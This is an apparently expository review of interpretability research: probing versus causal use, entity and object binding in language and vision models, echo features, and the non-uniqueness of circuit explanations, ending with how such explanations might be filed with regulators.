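On the evidence so far, a successful probe at Bob's tokens doesn't show that the model uses those tokens for information about Alice. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the distinction between available information and causally used information as well established. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues' work on amnesic probing (2021) with making it explicit. They removed the information a probe could read, measured the change in the model's behaviour, and found that a probe's accuracy need not match how important the information is to the task.

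A model can also fail to use information it needs to answer correctly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a probe on trials that a model had answered incorrectly. In one condition, the probe read the correct answer from the final layer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, can answer questions about Alice correctly from her own tokens, so it may not need the copy.

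A probe can be accurate without finding anything the model represents in ordinary text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to read a character's emotional state in dialogues, including states the character hides. With 15 possible emotions, its accuracy on new dialogues ranged from 38.6% to 82.6%, depending on the type of dialogue. But the natural texts that activated it most had little emotional content, and Sofroniew and colleagues suspect it had learned quirks of its training data.

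As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated Bogdan and Lindsey's experiments, but other work makes it plausible that models return to the original tokens to answer factual questions. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied prompts in which several operations change the entities' states. They found that models retrieve and combine the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than building up the state step by step as they read.

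Models can also recall far more pairs than the two that a token records most clearly. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models lists that assign a task to each entity, and recorded the length at which recall fell halfway to chance (*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, 2026). Qwen2.5-3B reached the test's limit of 24 pairs. Their experiments don't identify the mechanism, but a model that relied only on a current and a prior slot at one token couldn't recall that many.

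### Two bindings on one word

Bogdan and Lindsey also tried to force a model to record two relationships at one token. They used sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", then asked what one of the two people prepares or consumes. "Food" is the first token that shows what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes, so it is the natural place to record both facts.

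They tested 100 variations with four questions each, and in two control conditions they gave the model the same facts in an easier form:

- In the separated condition, each fact has its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."
- In the flipped condition, the object comes first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." The model can then record one fact at each name.

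Qwen3-32B barely did better than chance on the original sentences. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also made frequent errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both recent frontier models when the study came out in April 2026, succeeded most consistently. Most models were almost perfect in the separated condition, and performance was also much better in the flipped condition than on the original sentences.

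Even 75% accuracy wouldn't show that a model had recorded both facts. If it recorded only one fact at each object, it would answer half the questions correctly and guess the other half, for an expected accuracy of 50% + 25% = 75%.

Bogdan and Lindsey take the failures as evidence that models have difficulty storing and retrieving two bindings at one position. Unusual grammar could be part of the cause. In the original sentences, the object of "prepares" comes only after a second subject and verb, and neither control has this delay. Testing a sentence with the same delay but only one fact to record at the object would help distinguish the two explanations.

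The successes don't show how the better models do it. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest they might combine each subject and verb into a single vector, put each pair in its own slot, or spread the two facts over neighbouring tokens, such as "food" and the full stop. A model that spreads them out passes the test without storing two bindings at one position. A model could also restate the sentence as two simpler ones if it reasoned in writing before answering, but these tests didn't allow written reasoning.

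### Duplicate features for different roles

Two years before *Slot Machines*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, proposed that a network might hold several versions of the same feature for different roles. In their example, a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A · tᵢ₋₁

Here tᵢ is the vector at token i, and A is a matrix that rotates vectors. If v is the direction for toxic content, then Av is the direction for "the previous token was toxic". A sparse autoencoder trained on the result would probably list v and Av as unrelated features, although they represent the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features.

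They warned that, because of echo features, a direction that predicts a model's output well could be poor at controlling it. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at a harmless word that follows a toxic one. The probe learns Av and may predict toxic output well. But if the next word depends mainly on whether the current word is toxic, subtracting Av will do little to prevent toxic output. They presented this as speculation about an idealized network.

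The prior-entity slot closely resembles their example. A trait has one direction for the current person and another for the previous person. The previous-person direction predicts Alice's trait at Bob's tokens but does not control every answer about her. This is the best evidence so far that the problem they described occurs in a large language model, though one of the two null results is ambiguous.

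The evidence that one matrix produces all the duplicates is weaker. Wattenberg and Viégas proposed looking for a single linear map that pairs up many redundant features. If that map were a rotation, any two traits would be equally similar in both slots. In Bogdan and Lindsey's data, the similarities in the two slots correlated only modestly (r = .34). Noise in the probe's weights could partly explain why the correlation is not higher, or the model may alter the information as it copies it.

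Sofroniew and colleagues compared two sets of emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one for whoever is speaking and one for the other speaker. The two directions for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, but the pattern of similarities among all 171 emotions was highly consistent between the sets. The model used the same two sets whether the speakers were a human and an assistant or two generic characters, so the directions depend on whether a character is currently speaking, not on who the character is.

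This isn't an independent replication, because Lindsey was an author of both studies and the emotion study came first. The directions for the other speaker also partly reflect how the present speaker might react to the other's emotion, so they don't seem to be plain copies.

Models can also keep two values apart without a duplicate feature for each role. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied entities with two values, such as a flower that is red in reality but purple in a painting. They report that three models with about 3 billion parameters store both values in a common format and use a separate signal to select which one to read. A subspace trained to control that signal for one kind of context, such as beliefs, also worked for others, such as fiction or the past. To remove only the purple, a researcher would have to use the signal that ties it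 to the painting, because the colour is stored in the same format whichever context it belongs to.

When a model does use duplicates, a researcher who finds the direction for "tall" at tall people's own tokens and deletes it everywhere will leave most of the prior-entity copies in place. To remove Alice's trait from Bob's tokens, the researcher needs the direction for the previous person, and finding it requires labels for both people. According to Bogdan and Lindsey, the usual way of labelling autoencoder features, by looking at the text where they are most active, can miss a feature for "the previous person is tall" because it becomes active while the text is describing someone else.

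## What does ablating the same-object signal in vision models show?

A vision model that distinguishes objects needs some record of which patches belong to the same object. Li and colleagues looked for this record, which they call IsSameObject, in several vision transformers. They then scrambled it in one model and measured how much this harmed the model.

Most of the experiments use DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on images without human labels. The test images come from ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people outlined and named the objects.

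### Reading a relation from two patches

A probe for IsSameObject has to read two activations, x and y, because the relation is a property of a pair. Li and colleagues compared several ways to combine them:

- The linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores.
- The diagonal quadratic probe multiplies each number in x by the matching number in y, then takes a weighted sum of the products.
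- The full quadratic probe maps both patches to shorter vectors with the same matrix W, then takes their dot product, (Wx)·(Wy).
- The pointwise probes assign each patch to an object class or to an individual object, then compare the two assignments.

From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onward, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate. It beat the diagonal probe, which suggests that the signal is spread across many dimensions. It also beat the class probes, which suggests that the model represents more than the kind of object, since class alone can't distinguish patches from two different cars. Like this probe, attention compares positions through a dot product of two mapped vectors, so later layers could in principle use the signal in this form.

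The table gives the quadratic probe's accuracy at each model's best layer.

| Model | Training task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Match different views of an image | 90.2% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 84.2% |
| MAE | Fill in missing patches | 82.9% |
| Supervised vision transformer | Name the main object | 76.3% |
| None (always answer "different") | – | 72.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that binding depends on the training task and is weak in the supervised model. MAE's place in this ranking is doubtful, because they describe it in an appendix figure caption as close to the baseline, with little or no binding.

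The baseline is high because only 27.4% of the pairs come from the same object, so always answering "different" is right for 72.6% of them. A simple threshold on the distance between the two embeddings reaches 77.2%. The probe on DINOv2-Large reaches 90.2%, well above both, but it could still miss many same-object pairs. If all its errors (9.8% of all pairs) were on same-object pairs, it would miss 36% of those (9.8/27.4).

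### Why linear erasure finds nothing to remove

A small example shows why this relation needs a quadratic probe. Suppose each image contains two objects of equal size, and the model adds a tag of +1 to every patch of one object and −1 to every patch of the other. Which object gets +1 is arbitrary in each image. A random pair of patches is then equally likely to have any of the four combinations of tags.

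| First tag | Second tag | Sum | Product | Same object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 | Yes |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | No |

The product of the two patches' tags always shows whether they belong to the same object. One tag alone gives no information about this, because a patch tagged +1 is equally likely to be paired with a patch from its own object or from the other one.

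A linear probe that adds the two scores would have to give a high output when the sum is 2 or −2 and a low output when it is 0, which no straight line can do. A well-placed threshold still gets three of the four rows right. But the average sum is 0 for both answers, so by the theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the patches. For the same reason, LEACE would change nothing if a researcher fitted it to pairs labeled by whether both patches belong to the same object.

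Labels for single patches don't help either. The tags are arbitrary, so a label such as "belongs to the larger object" doesn't correlate with them across images.

The tag lies along a single direction, so projecting that direction out of every patch would remove the relation completely. Linear erasure fails here only because it cannot find the direction from the label. A quadratic probe can find it by comparing pairs of patches.

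### Splitting each patch into two parts

To ablate the signal in DINOv2, Li and colleagues assume that the activation at each patch is a sum:

h = f + b

The feature part f holds the patch's own properties, such as texture and shape. The binding part b determines which other patches belong with that patch. The paper estimates b by projecting the activation onto the subspace that the quadratic probe learned, and acknowledges that splitting the activation cleanly into f and b is a simplification.

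Evidence for the split between features and binding comes from a test with four identical red cars, placed so that the patch grid cut each one in the same way. Subtracting a patch of the first car from the matching patch of another should cancel the features and leave the difference in binding. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars, along just three directions.

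Location alone could produce the same clusters. Every patch of the second car is offset from its counterpart in the first by the same distance and direction. If a model encoded only the coordinates of each patch, and did so linearly, the differences would also form one tight cluster per car. Li and colleagues assign any difference due to position to b. They also prove that an attention layer gives identical outputs for two identical patches unless the model has information about their positions. So for exact duplicates, the binding part must depend on location in some way.

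### Shuffling and injecting the binding part

The ablation takes place at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, where the probe is most accurate. Li and colleagues leave f in place, move the binding parts to randomly chosen patches within the same image, and run the remaining layers. They measure the damage in three ways:

- Semantic segmentation requires a class for each patch, so patches of two different cars should both get the label "car".
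- Instance segmentation also requires telling the two cars apart.
- The DINO loss is part of what DINOv2 learned to minimize. A "student" network sees one view of an image and has to match a "teacher" network's output for another view. In this test the same pretrained model plays both roles.

They also tried the opposite of a shuffle. Using the true outlines of the objects, they moved each patch's binding part towards the average for its object, b̄:

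b̃ = (1 − α)b̄ + αb

At α = 1 nothing changes, and at α = 0 every patch of an object has the same binding part.

| Measure | Unchanged | Half shuffled | All shuffled | Injection, α = 0.5 | Injection, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation | 44.14% | 41.03% | 39.20% | 44.91% | 43.59% |
| Instance segmentation | 35.14% | 31.39% | 28.19% | 36.37% | 37.02% |
| DINO loss | 0.6182 | 0.6591 | 0.6749 | – | – |

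The full shuffle lowers the instance score by about 20% but the semantic score by only 11%. This fits the hypothesis, since telling two cars apart depends more on binding than naming them does. Full injection raises the instance score and slightly lowers the semantic score.

Shuffling also removes more of the signal in some images than in others. If an object covers 60% of the image, a patch of that object has a 60% chance of receiving a binding part from the same object, which preserves much of the relation. In a crowded image, nearly every patch receives one from outside its own object. The average drop therefore combines images that kept much of the signal with images that lost almost all of it.

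### What else the shuffle moves

The shuffle moves everything in the probe's subspace, which may include information unrelated to objects, most obviously location. Li and colleagues found that the error of a probe for patch coordinates rose markedly only at layer 21, so the model still had fairly precise location information at layer 18, where they applied the shuffle.

In the toy example, suppose the tag were −1 on the left half of the image and +1 on the right, with one object in each half. The quadratic probe would be perfect, even though the model would encode nothing about objects. Shuffling the tags would mark many left-hand patches as being on the right. A segmentation method that uses location (sky, for example, is usually at the top of a photograph) would then lose accuracy for a reason unrelated to binding.

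Class is the other candidate. Patches of one object always have the same class, so training on ADE20K favors a probe whose subspace includes class. Shuffling would then move some of the "car" information to a patch of road, and even semantic segmentation would get worse. In one test image with three red cars, DINOv2's middle layers distinguished the cars, while its later layers increasingly treated them as the same object.

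Li and colleagues report no control that ablates a matched random subspace, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from simply disturbing the activations rather than removing the same-object signal. This control is especially important for interpreting the rise in the DINO loss, because the network was trained to reduce that loss and almost any disturbance would raise it.

Injection has a similar problem, because averaging within the true outlines adds information about where the objects are. Averaging colour within those outlines would add the same information, so a better instance score doesn't show that the model had been using b. The gain of 1.88 points is also small considering how much the true outlines help.

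### New heads for damaged activations

The segmentation scores come from linear heads, simple classifiers that read the model's last layer. A head trained on normal activations might fail on shuffled ones only because they differ from its training data. Li and colleagues mostly ruled this out by training new heads on the altered activations. However, the transformer layers between the shuffle and the head kept their old weights, so they could still fail for this reason.

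A head retrained after the shuffling can use any surviving information about objects, including copies that the original head did not use. The drop to 28.19% therefore measures how much information a linear head can no longer recover, and may understate how much the original head relied on the shuffled part.

The DINO loss needs no new head, so it gives more information about the model itself. But Li and colleagues left out iBOT, another term in DINOv2's training objective, to simplify the calculation. iBOT compares individual patches, so one would most expect a relation between patches to matter there.

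The paper's abstract states that the signal "actively guides attention" and that the ablation implies that binding serves the training objective. The evidence about attention is a correlation between attention weights and IsSameObject scores in an image with two identical cars, which was 0.163 and 0.201 in the middle layers. The higher value corresponds to only 4% of the variation. Nearby patches could also have both higher scores and more attention between them, which would produce a correlation even if the signal did not guide attention.

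The limitations section more carefully states that the ablation "falls short of demonstrating a causal link to downstream task performance". This is the better summary of the experiment. Scrambling this subspace does cause worse scores, but the experiment doesn't show which of the subspace's contents is responsible.

### Binding weakens with distance

The probe's single accuracy figure averages over pairs at different distances. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) trained similar probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then tested them on same-object pairs at various distances. The probabilities of "same object" below are for DINOv3-Large, a successor to DINOv2, with distances in patches.

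| Object size | 0–3 | 3–6 | 6–10 | 10–15 | 15–22 | 22–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 patches | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 | – |
| More than 64 patches | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The two rows are close, so distance matters more than the size of the object. Large objects do worse mainly because they contain more distant pairs. On same-object pairs, accuracy fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for the largest ones. Singal describes the decline with the formula

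P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance and λ sets how quickly the local part fades. On COCO, another set of labelled photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and the floor c was about 0.43. So the local part falls to 37% of its initial strength after 5.5 patches and 14% after 11, while the floor stays the same at any distance.

Singal argues that the floor reflects object class. Probes were worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, by 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3 at the layers where the gap was largest. Matching the pairs by distance or object size barely changed the gap. A classifier based only on the similarity of the two activations had gaps of 4.8 and 6.0 points. At layer 18 of DINOv2, which Li and colleagues shuffled, the probe's gap was 6.8 points.

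The decline appeared with three types of probe, so Singal concludes that it comes from the representation, not the probe. This doesn't follow, because all three learned from the same kind of pairs. Two patches of one object are usually close together and always have the same class, while patches of different objects are often far apart and differ in class. Any probe trained on such pairs can improve its accuracy by using distance and class as shortcuts. Training on pairs matched for both would help distinguish a limited representation from a probe that learned a shortcut. The floor of 0.43 is also hard to interpret, because the curves cover only same-object pairs. It indicates binding only if equally distant patches of different objects score lower.

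The shuffle scrambles whatever the probe uses, so which explanation is right makes little difference to the ablation. If the probe relies on location and class, the shuffled part contains location and class, whether or not the model has a better record of objects elsewhere.

Singal's results are also relevant to the doubtful ranking of MAE. Singal measured how often the probe scores a random same-object pair above a random different-object pair; guessing would give 0.5. CLIP reached 0.85 and MAE only 0.54, which supports the appendix of Li and colleagues over their table. Singal tested only one layer and one type of probe in each of these models, so the signal could be stronger elsewhere in MAE.

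The decline might come from how models link patches. *I Walk the Line* (2026) reports that several vision transformers have attention heads that track continuity across patch borders, and that these heads help produce the vectors used for binding. Linking neighbours this way would work better over short distances. Singal doesn't test this or any other cause, but suggests disturbing the position information as a next step.

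Even a perfect IsSameObject signal would solve only part of the binding problem, which *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines in terms of features. A model could record that two patches belong to the same object and still fail to connect the colour in one with the shape in the other.

### Swapping tags in vision-language models

Vision-language models make it easier to test binding by intervention because researchers can ask them about particular objects. A vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into tokens, which a language model processes along with the text.

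In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) asked Qwen2-VL-7B for the colour of one shape in images of four objects in a two-by-two grid. Their patching experiments suggest that the model first locates the object, mainly with heads in layers 18 to 21, and then uses the location to retrieve the object's features, mainly in layers 21 to 27. They call the record of the location a position ID.

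To test this, they measured the average difference between the attention keys at two places in the grid. They added this difference to the keys of one object's patches and subtracted it from those of the other, much as Feng and Steinhardt swapped binding IDs in text. If the model matches position IDs, it should report the other object's colour. The swap was 93% to 99% effective in layers 21 to 28, depending on the pair of places, and much less effective in earlier layers.

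Answers that consistently give the other object's colour are more convincing evidence than a drop in a segmentation score. Random damage would make the answers worse, but it would rarely produce that colour so consistently. Editing only the keys also changed which patches the heads attended to, while leaving intact the content they could retrieve from each patch.

The result also affects how to control for location in the DINOv2 experiment. In Qwen2-VL-7B, location seems to be the tag itself, so a control that removed every effect of location would also remove binding. A sharper test in DINOv2 would be to swap the average binding parts of two cars in one image, or to give both cars the same one. If b marks objects, giving both cars the same average binding part should make a fixed instance head merge them, while a semantic head still labels both "car".

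Assouel and colleagues also tried to correct the model's mistakes. The model makes more errors when the objects share colours and shapes, and its position information is weaker in those images. At layer 18, they replaced the last token's activation with an average from easier images in which the target was in the same place. On a four-by-four grid, this raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, about halfway to the 79% reached on the easier images. But the replacement also supplies the target's position, so it would help whether the original position ID was weak, wrong or missing.

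### Copies in the background

The position IDs appear in the background as well as on the objects. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used images with three squares in a row or column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of another. They trained probes to predict a square's place in the order from its tokens. The same probes gave consistent predictions on the background, in strips lined up with each square.

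They then exchanged the left and right squares' tokens with tokens from another image, keeping the colours the same so that only the order information changed. Exchanging the squares' tokens alone didn't reliably change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, but exchanging the background strips as well reliably changed it at any layer up to 24. The second intervention is far larger, since two full strips would cover 96 of the 144 image tokens and the two squares cover only 8. These results are consistent with many redundant copies of the order information, most of which would remain after an ablation limited to the object.

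Removing the order from the whole image revealed another backup. Cui and colleagues replaced each square with a square of the same colour from the middle of an otherwise empty image, and replaced the background with one from an empty image. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the 33.3% expected by chance. Exchanging only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 of the language model now changed the answer. The language model had apparently rebuilt the order there and stored it at the objects. So the squares' tokens seem to matter for order only when the vision encoder's information is gone.

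Some models combine several kinds of tag. *Who Says What* (2026) finds both position IDs and time IDs in models that process sound as well as images. Patching in a state from an input where two animals had traded places directed the model to the other animal's position. On more realistic material, position IDs were prominent at an earlier token and time IDs at the last token, so the tag to ablate can depend on the token.

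Cui and colleagues also include the kind of random control that the DINOv2 experiment lacks. They added their probes' directions to every image token of ordinary COCO photographs to strengthen the information about order. For comparison, they added random directions instead.

| Direction added | Gemma-3-4b, accuracy | Errors corrected | Qwen2-VL-2B, accuracy | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
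| None | 53% | – | 60% | – |
| Random | 57% | 9.6% | 65% | 13.1% |
| Order | 72% | 40.2% | 82% | 54.5% |

These results use a strength chosen separately for each question, which may exaggerate the gains from both kinds of direction. But the gains from the order directions persisted when Cui and colleagues chose the strength using other questions. The random directions carried no particular information about order, yet they corrected about a quarter as many errors as the order directions. The order directions also lowered accuracy by up to 5 points on seven tests of non-spatial questions.

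## Do these tests single out one explanation?

Scrambling the same-object signal in DINOv2 lowered its scores, but the scrambled subspace may also have held location or object class. The experiment therefore leaves at least three possible explanations for the drop. Whether further tests could rule out all but one is a question of identifiability.

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of parameter values. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations of neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same standards.

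Here, an explanation means an algorithm together with its location in the network. A circuit is identifiable if only one set of components and connections reproduces the model's behaviour. Identifiability clearly fails when two faithful circuits share few connections, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls strong non-uniqueness. An algorithm is identifiable if only one series of steps matches the network's internal states.

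Two explanations can differ without conflicting, for instance if one is more detailed. Méloux and colleagues count them as conflicting only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ on the algorithm or its location.

### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can check every possible explanation of a large model, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to test nearly all of them. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination, ran whatever remained as a separate network, and found that 85 of these circuits made no errors.

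They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A reading counted as valid if every neuron's activations were consistent with its gate. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, or about 45,500 in total across all circuits.

Two readings from another XOR network of the same size show how this happens. In one circuit, two first-layer neurons, h₁ and h₂, are most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. To read such a neuron as a gate, a researcher must choose a cutoff and treat activations above it as 1. With a cutoff of −0.003, h₁ is 1 unless both inputs are 1, but with a cutoff of 0.321, it is 1 only when both inputs are 0. The same choice exists for h₂.

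| Inputs | Reading A: h₁ is "not both" | Reading A: h₂ is "neither" | Reading B: h₁ is "neither" | Reading B: h₂ is "not both" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both readings, the output is 1 when "not both" is 1 and "neither" is 0. The two neurons have opposite roles in the two readings, yet both readings fit every activation on every input.

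We could distinguish readings A and B by running the network on (0, 1) and replacing h₁ with its value from (0, 0). In reading A, "not both" is true of both inputs, so the output should stay 1. In reading B, "neither" changes from 0 to 1, so the output should become 0. The output can't be both 1 and 0, so at least one reading would fail.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) turns this kind of experiment into a score. A researcher proposes an algorithm and decides which neurons hold each of its intermediate values. For one such value V, the test goes as follows:

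1. Choose a base input b and a source input s.
2. Run the algorithm on b, but give V the value it has on s.
3. Run the network on b, but give the neurons assigned to V the activations they have on s.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

IIA is the share of all pairs (b, s) for which the algorithm and the network agree. XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs. A score of 1 means the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every replacement.

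This is a harder test, but more than one explanation still got a perfect score. In the main XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to assign their intermediate values to neurons with an IIA of 1. Each algorithm had perfect assignments in several places. In the network with h₁ and h₂, they tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and four had valid assignments, so the interventions eliminated most of the candidates but didn't narrow them down to one.

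The counts make some of these competing explanations look more troubling than they are. If one neuron passes its value unchanged to another in the next layer, the same algorithm fits equally well at either neuron. Under Méloux and colleagues' definition, these are two incompatible explanations, but most researchers would probably see them as one signal moving through the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had only one perfect assignment. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, until it had four gates to compute. A network that computes more gates may have less spare capacity for alternative routes.

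Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

### Different circuits in language models

Circuits extracted from language models vary widely. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which the model reads five words, then a target word, then ten distractors. When the five words appear again, the model should continue with the target. They took the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control, and extracted a circuit three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, goes through connections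 one at a time and removes those whose resample ablation barely changes the output.

Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. In the largest model, two circuits extracted from the same frequency band overlapped by only 0.39, and circuits from different bands by 0.37. The difference was small but statistically reliable, so the model might copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

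Testing the circuits on each other's inputs did not support this. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found only in one band's circuits and added them to the core found in all conditions. On average, this raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. They also copied residual-stream activations at the last position from one prompt to another. In all models but the smallest, the output matched the donor prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the donor came from the same band.

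Small transformers trained on a task with two known mechanisms provided a check that the transfer test can detect a difference. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the rule was to copy a word from the prompt or to recall an answer from a memorized table. In six trained models, ablating the attention heads in the upper three layers impaired only copying, and ablating the MLPs in those layers impaired only recall. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions under one rule. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

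This control shows that the procedure can detect two mechanisms that depend on different components, but not that it can detect two mechanisms inside the same component.

### The same connection at different positions

ACDC doesn't distinguish between positions, so if rare and common words used the same connection at different positions, it would appear identically in both circuits. Moving a circuit to another band would also preserve the connection at every position, so the transfer test could overstate how similar the bands are.

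To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues used the gradient method EAP-IG to score each connection separately at each position. They then compared how circuits spread the scores of their shared connections over the five repeated words. In every model, the similarity was slightly but reliably higher for circuits from the same band (0.981 to 0.995, where 1 means an identical spread) than for circuits from different bands (0.978 to 0.990).

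Adding signed scores across positions cancels 7% to 13% of their total size, because some connections help at one position and hurt at another. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore can't say how much of this gap comes from using different connections and how much from using the same ones at different positions. They also didn't repeat the transfer test with circuits that distinguish positions, so the gap may have no effect on behaviour.

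The check also omits part of the mechanism. In the usual account of copying, one head at the target word records which word came before it, and a later head uses this record when the five words appear again. The clean and corrupted prompts are identical up to the repetition, so every score at those earlier positions is exactly zero. The first head would therefore score zero at the target word even if copying were impossible without it.

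### Do equivalent circuits agree on individual prompts?

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) argues that circuits found with different settings are not interchangeable. The study varied seven choices that analysts make when looking for a circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, including the search objective, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts and the evaluation metric. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections.

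Mahale then checked whether the circuits answered the same prompts correctly. They agreed on 60% of prompts, hardly more than their accuracy would predict by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale takes this as a rebuttal of the claim that different circuits implement the same computation.

This argument is weaker than it looks. A third of the circuits each contained 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits of that size answered only about 51% of prompts correctly, so they are too inaccurate to be equally good explanations. The largest circuits reached about 95% accuracy and agreed with each other on 92% of prompts. Their kappa was still below 0.05, but when circuits are nearly always right, kappa depends mostly on whether they make the same rare mistakes.

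Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a kappa near zero between circuits from the same frequency band, although those circuits worked almost perfectly on each other's inputs. Kappa could therefore be low even if there is one shared mechanism that each circuit damages slightly differently. Testing only Mahale's accurate circuits for transfer would be a better way to settle the disagreement.

### Separate groups of neurons with the same effect

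Different circuits for the same behavior can also have no parts in common. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for such cases within small groups of neurons. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", the model must first identify the main character as Simba. For each question of this kind, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. This usually made the model rank the intermediate answer ("Simba") above the final one ("Scar"), while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

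Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Two subsets are disjoint if they have no neuron in common.

| Model | Questions | Changed by all 12 neurons | Smallest sufficient subset | Changed by disjoint subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

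Disjoint subsets could change the answer more often when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the normal gap between the logits of the right answer and the intermediate one. Disjoint subsets could change the answer in 13 of 15 cases where this gap was below 4, and in 4 of 13 where it was 4 or more. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data and calls the pattern exploratory.

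Additive effects may explain much of why separate groups of neurons can each change the answer. Suppose that the 12 neurons together shift the gap by 6 logits and that their effects add up. If the normal gap is 2.5, two separate groups that each contribute 3 can both change the answer. If the gap is 4, two separate groups would need a combined shift of more than 8 for both to change it, so at most one can. The effects Yavuz measured were close to additive. Disjoint groups may therefore be parts of one large pool of small contributions, and the number of sufficient groups depends partly on the size of the normal gap.

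The experiments changed activations only at the last token. Changing them at earlier tokens might reveal further alternatives, or show that the same neurons do something else there.

### Explanations filed with regulators

Non-uniqueness matters in practice if a company has to explain its system to an authority. According to Mahale, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that includes the system's general logic. A provider might use a circuit to describe that logic. Mahale used fixed code to turn each of the 7,561 circuits into a short statement of the kind a provider might file, so differences in wording played no part. Each statement specified whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves.

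| What all analysts have in common | Pairs of circuits with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the model and task | 73.2% |
| The search objective | 70.2% |
| The ablation method | 70.1% |
| The evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| The circuit size, with no mention of size in the statement | 27.1% |

The most common statement was that many components in early layers produce the behaviour, and the next most common was that a few components in late layers do. Two competent analysts could therefore reach contradictory explanations of the same model.

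Mahale proposes that a provider should declare all the settings a competent analyst could defend, and that a regulator should accept a statement only if a large enough share of those settings leads to it. The most common statement in the study reached 41.1%, below the most lenient threshold of 80%.

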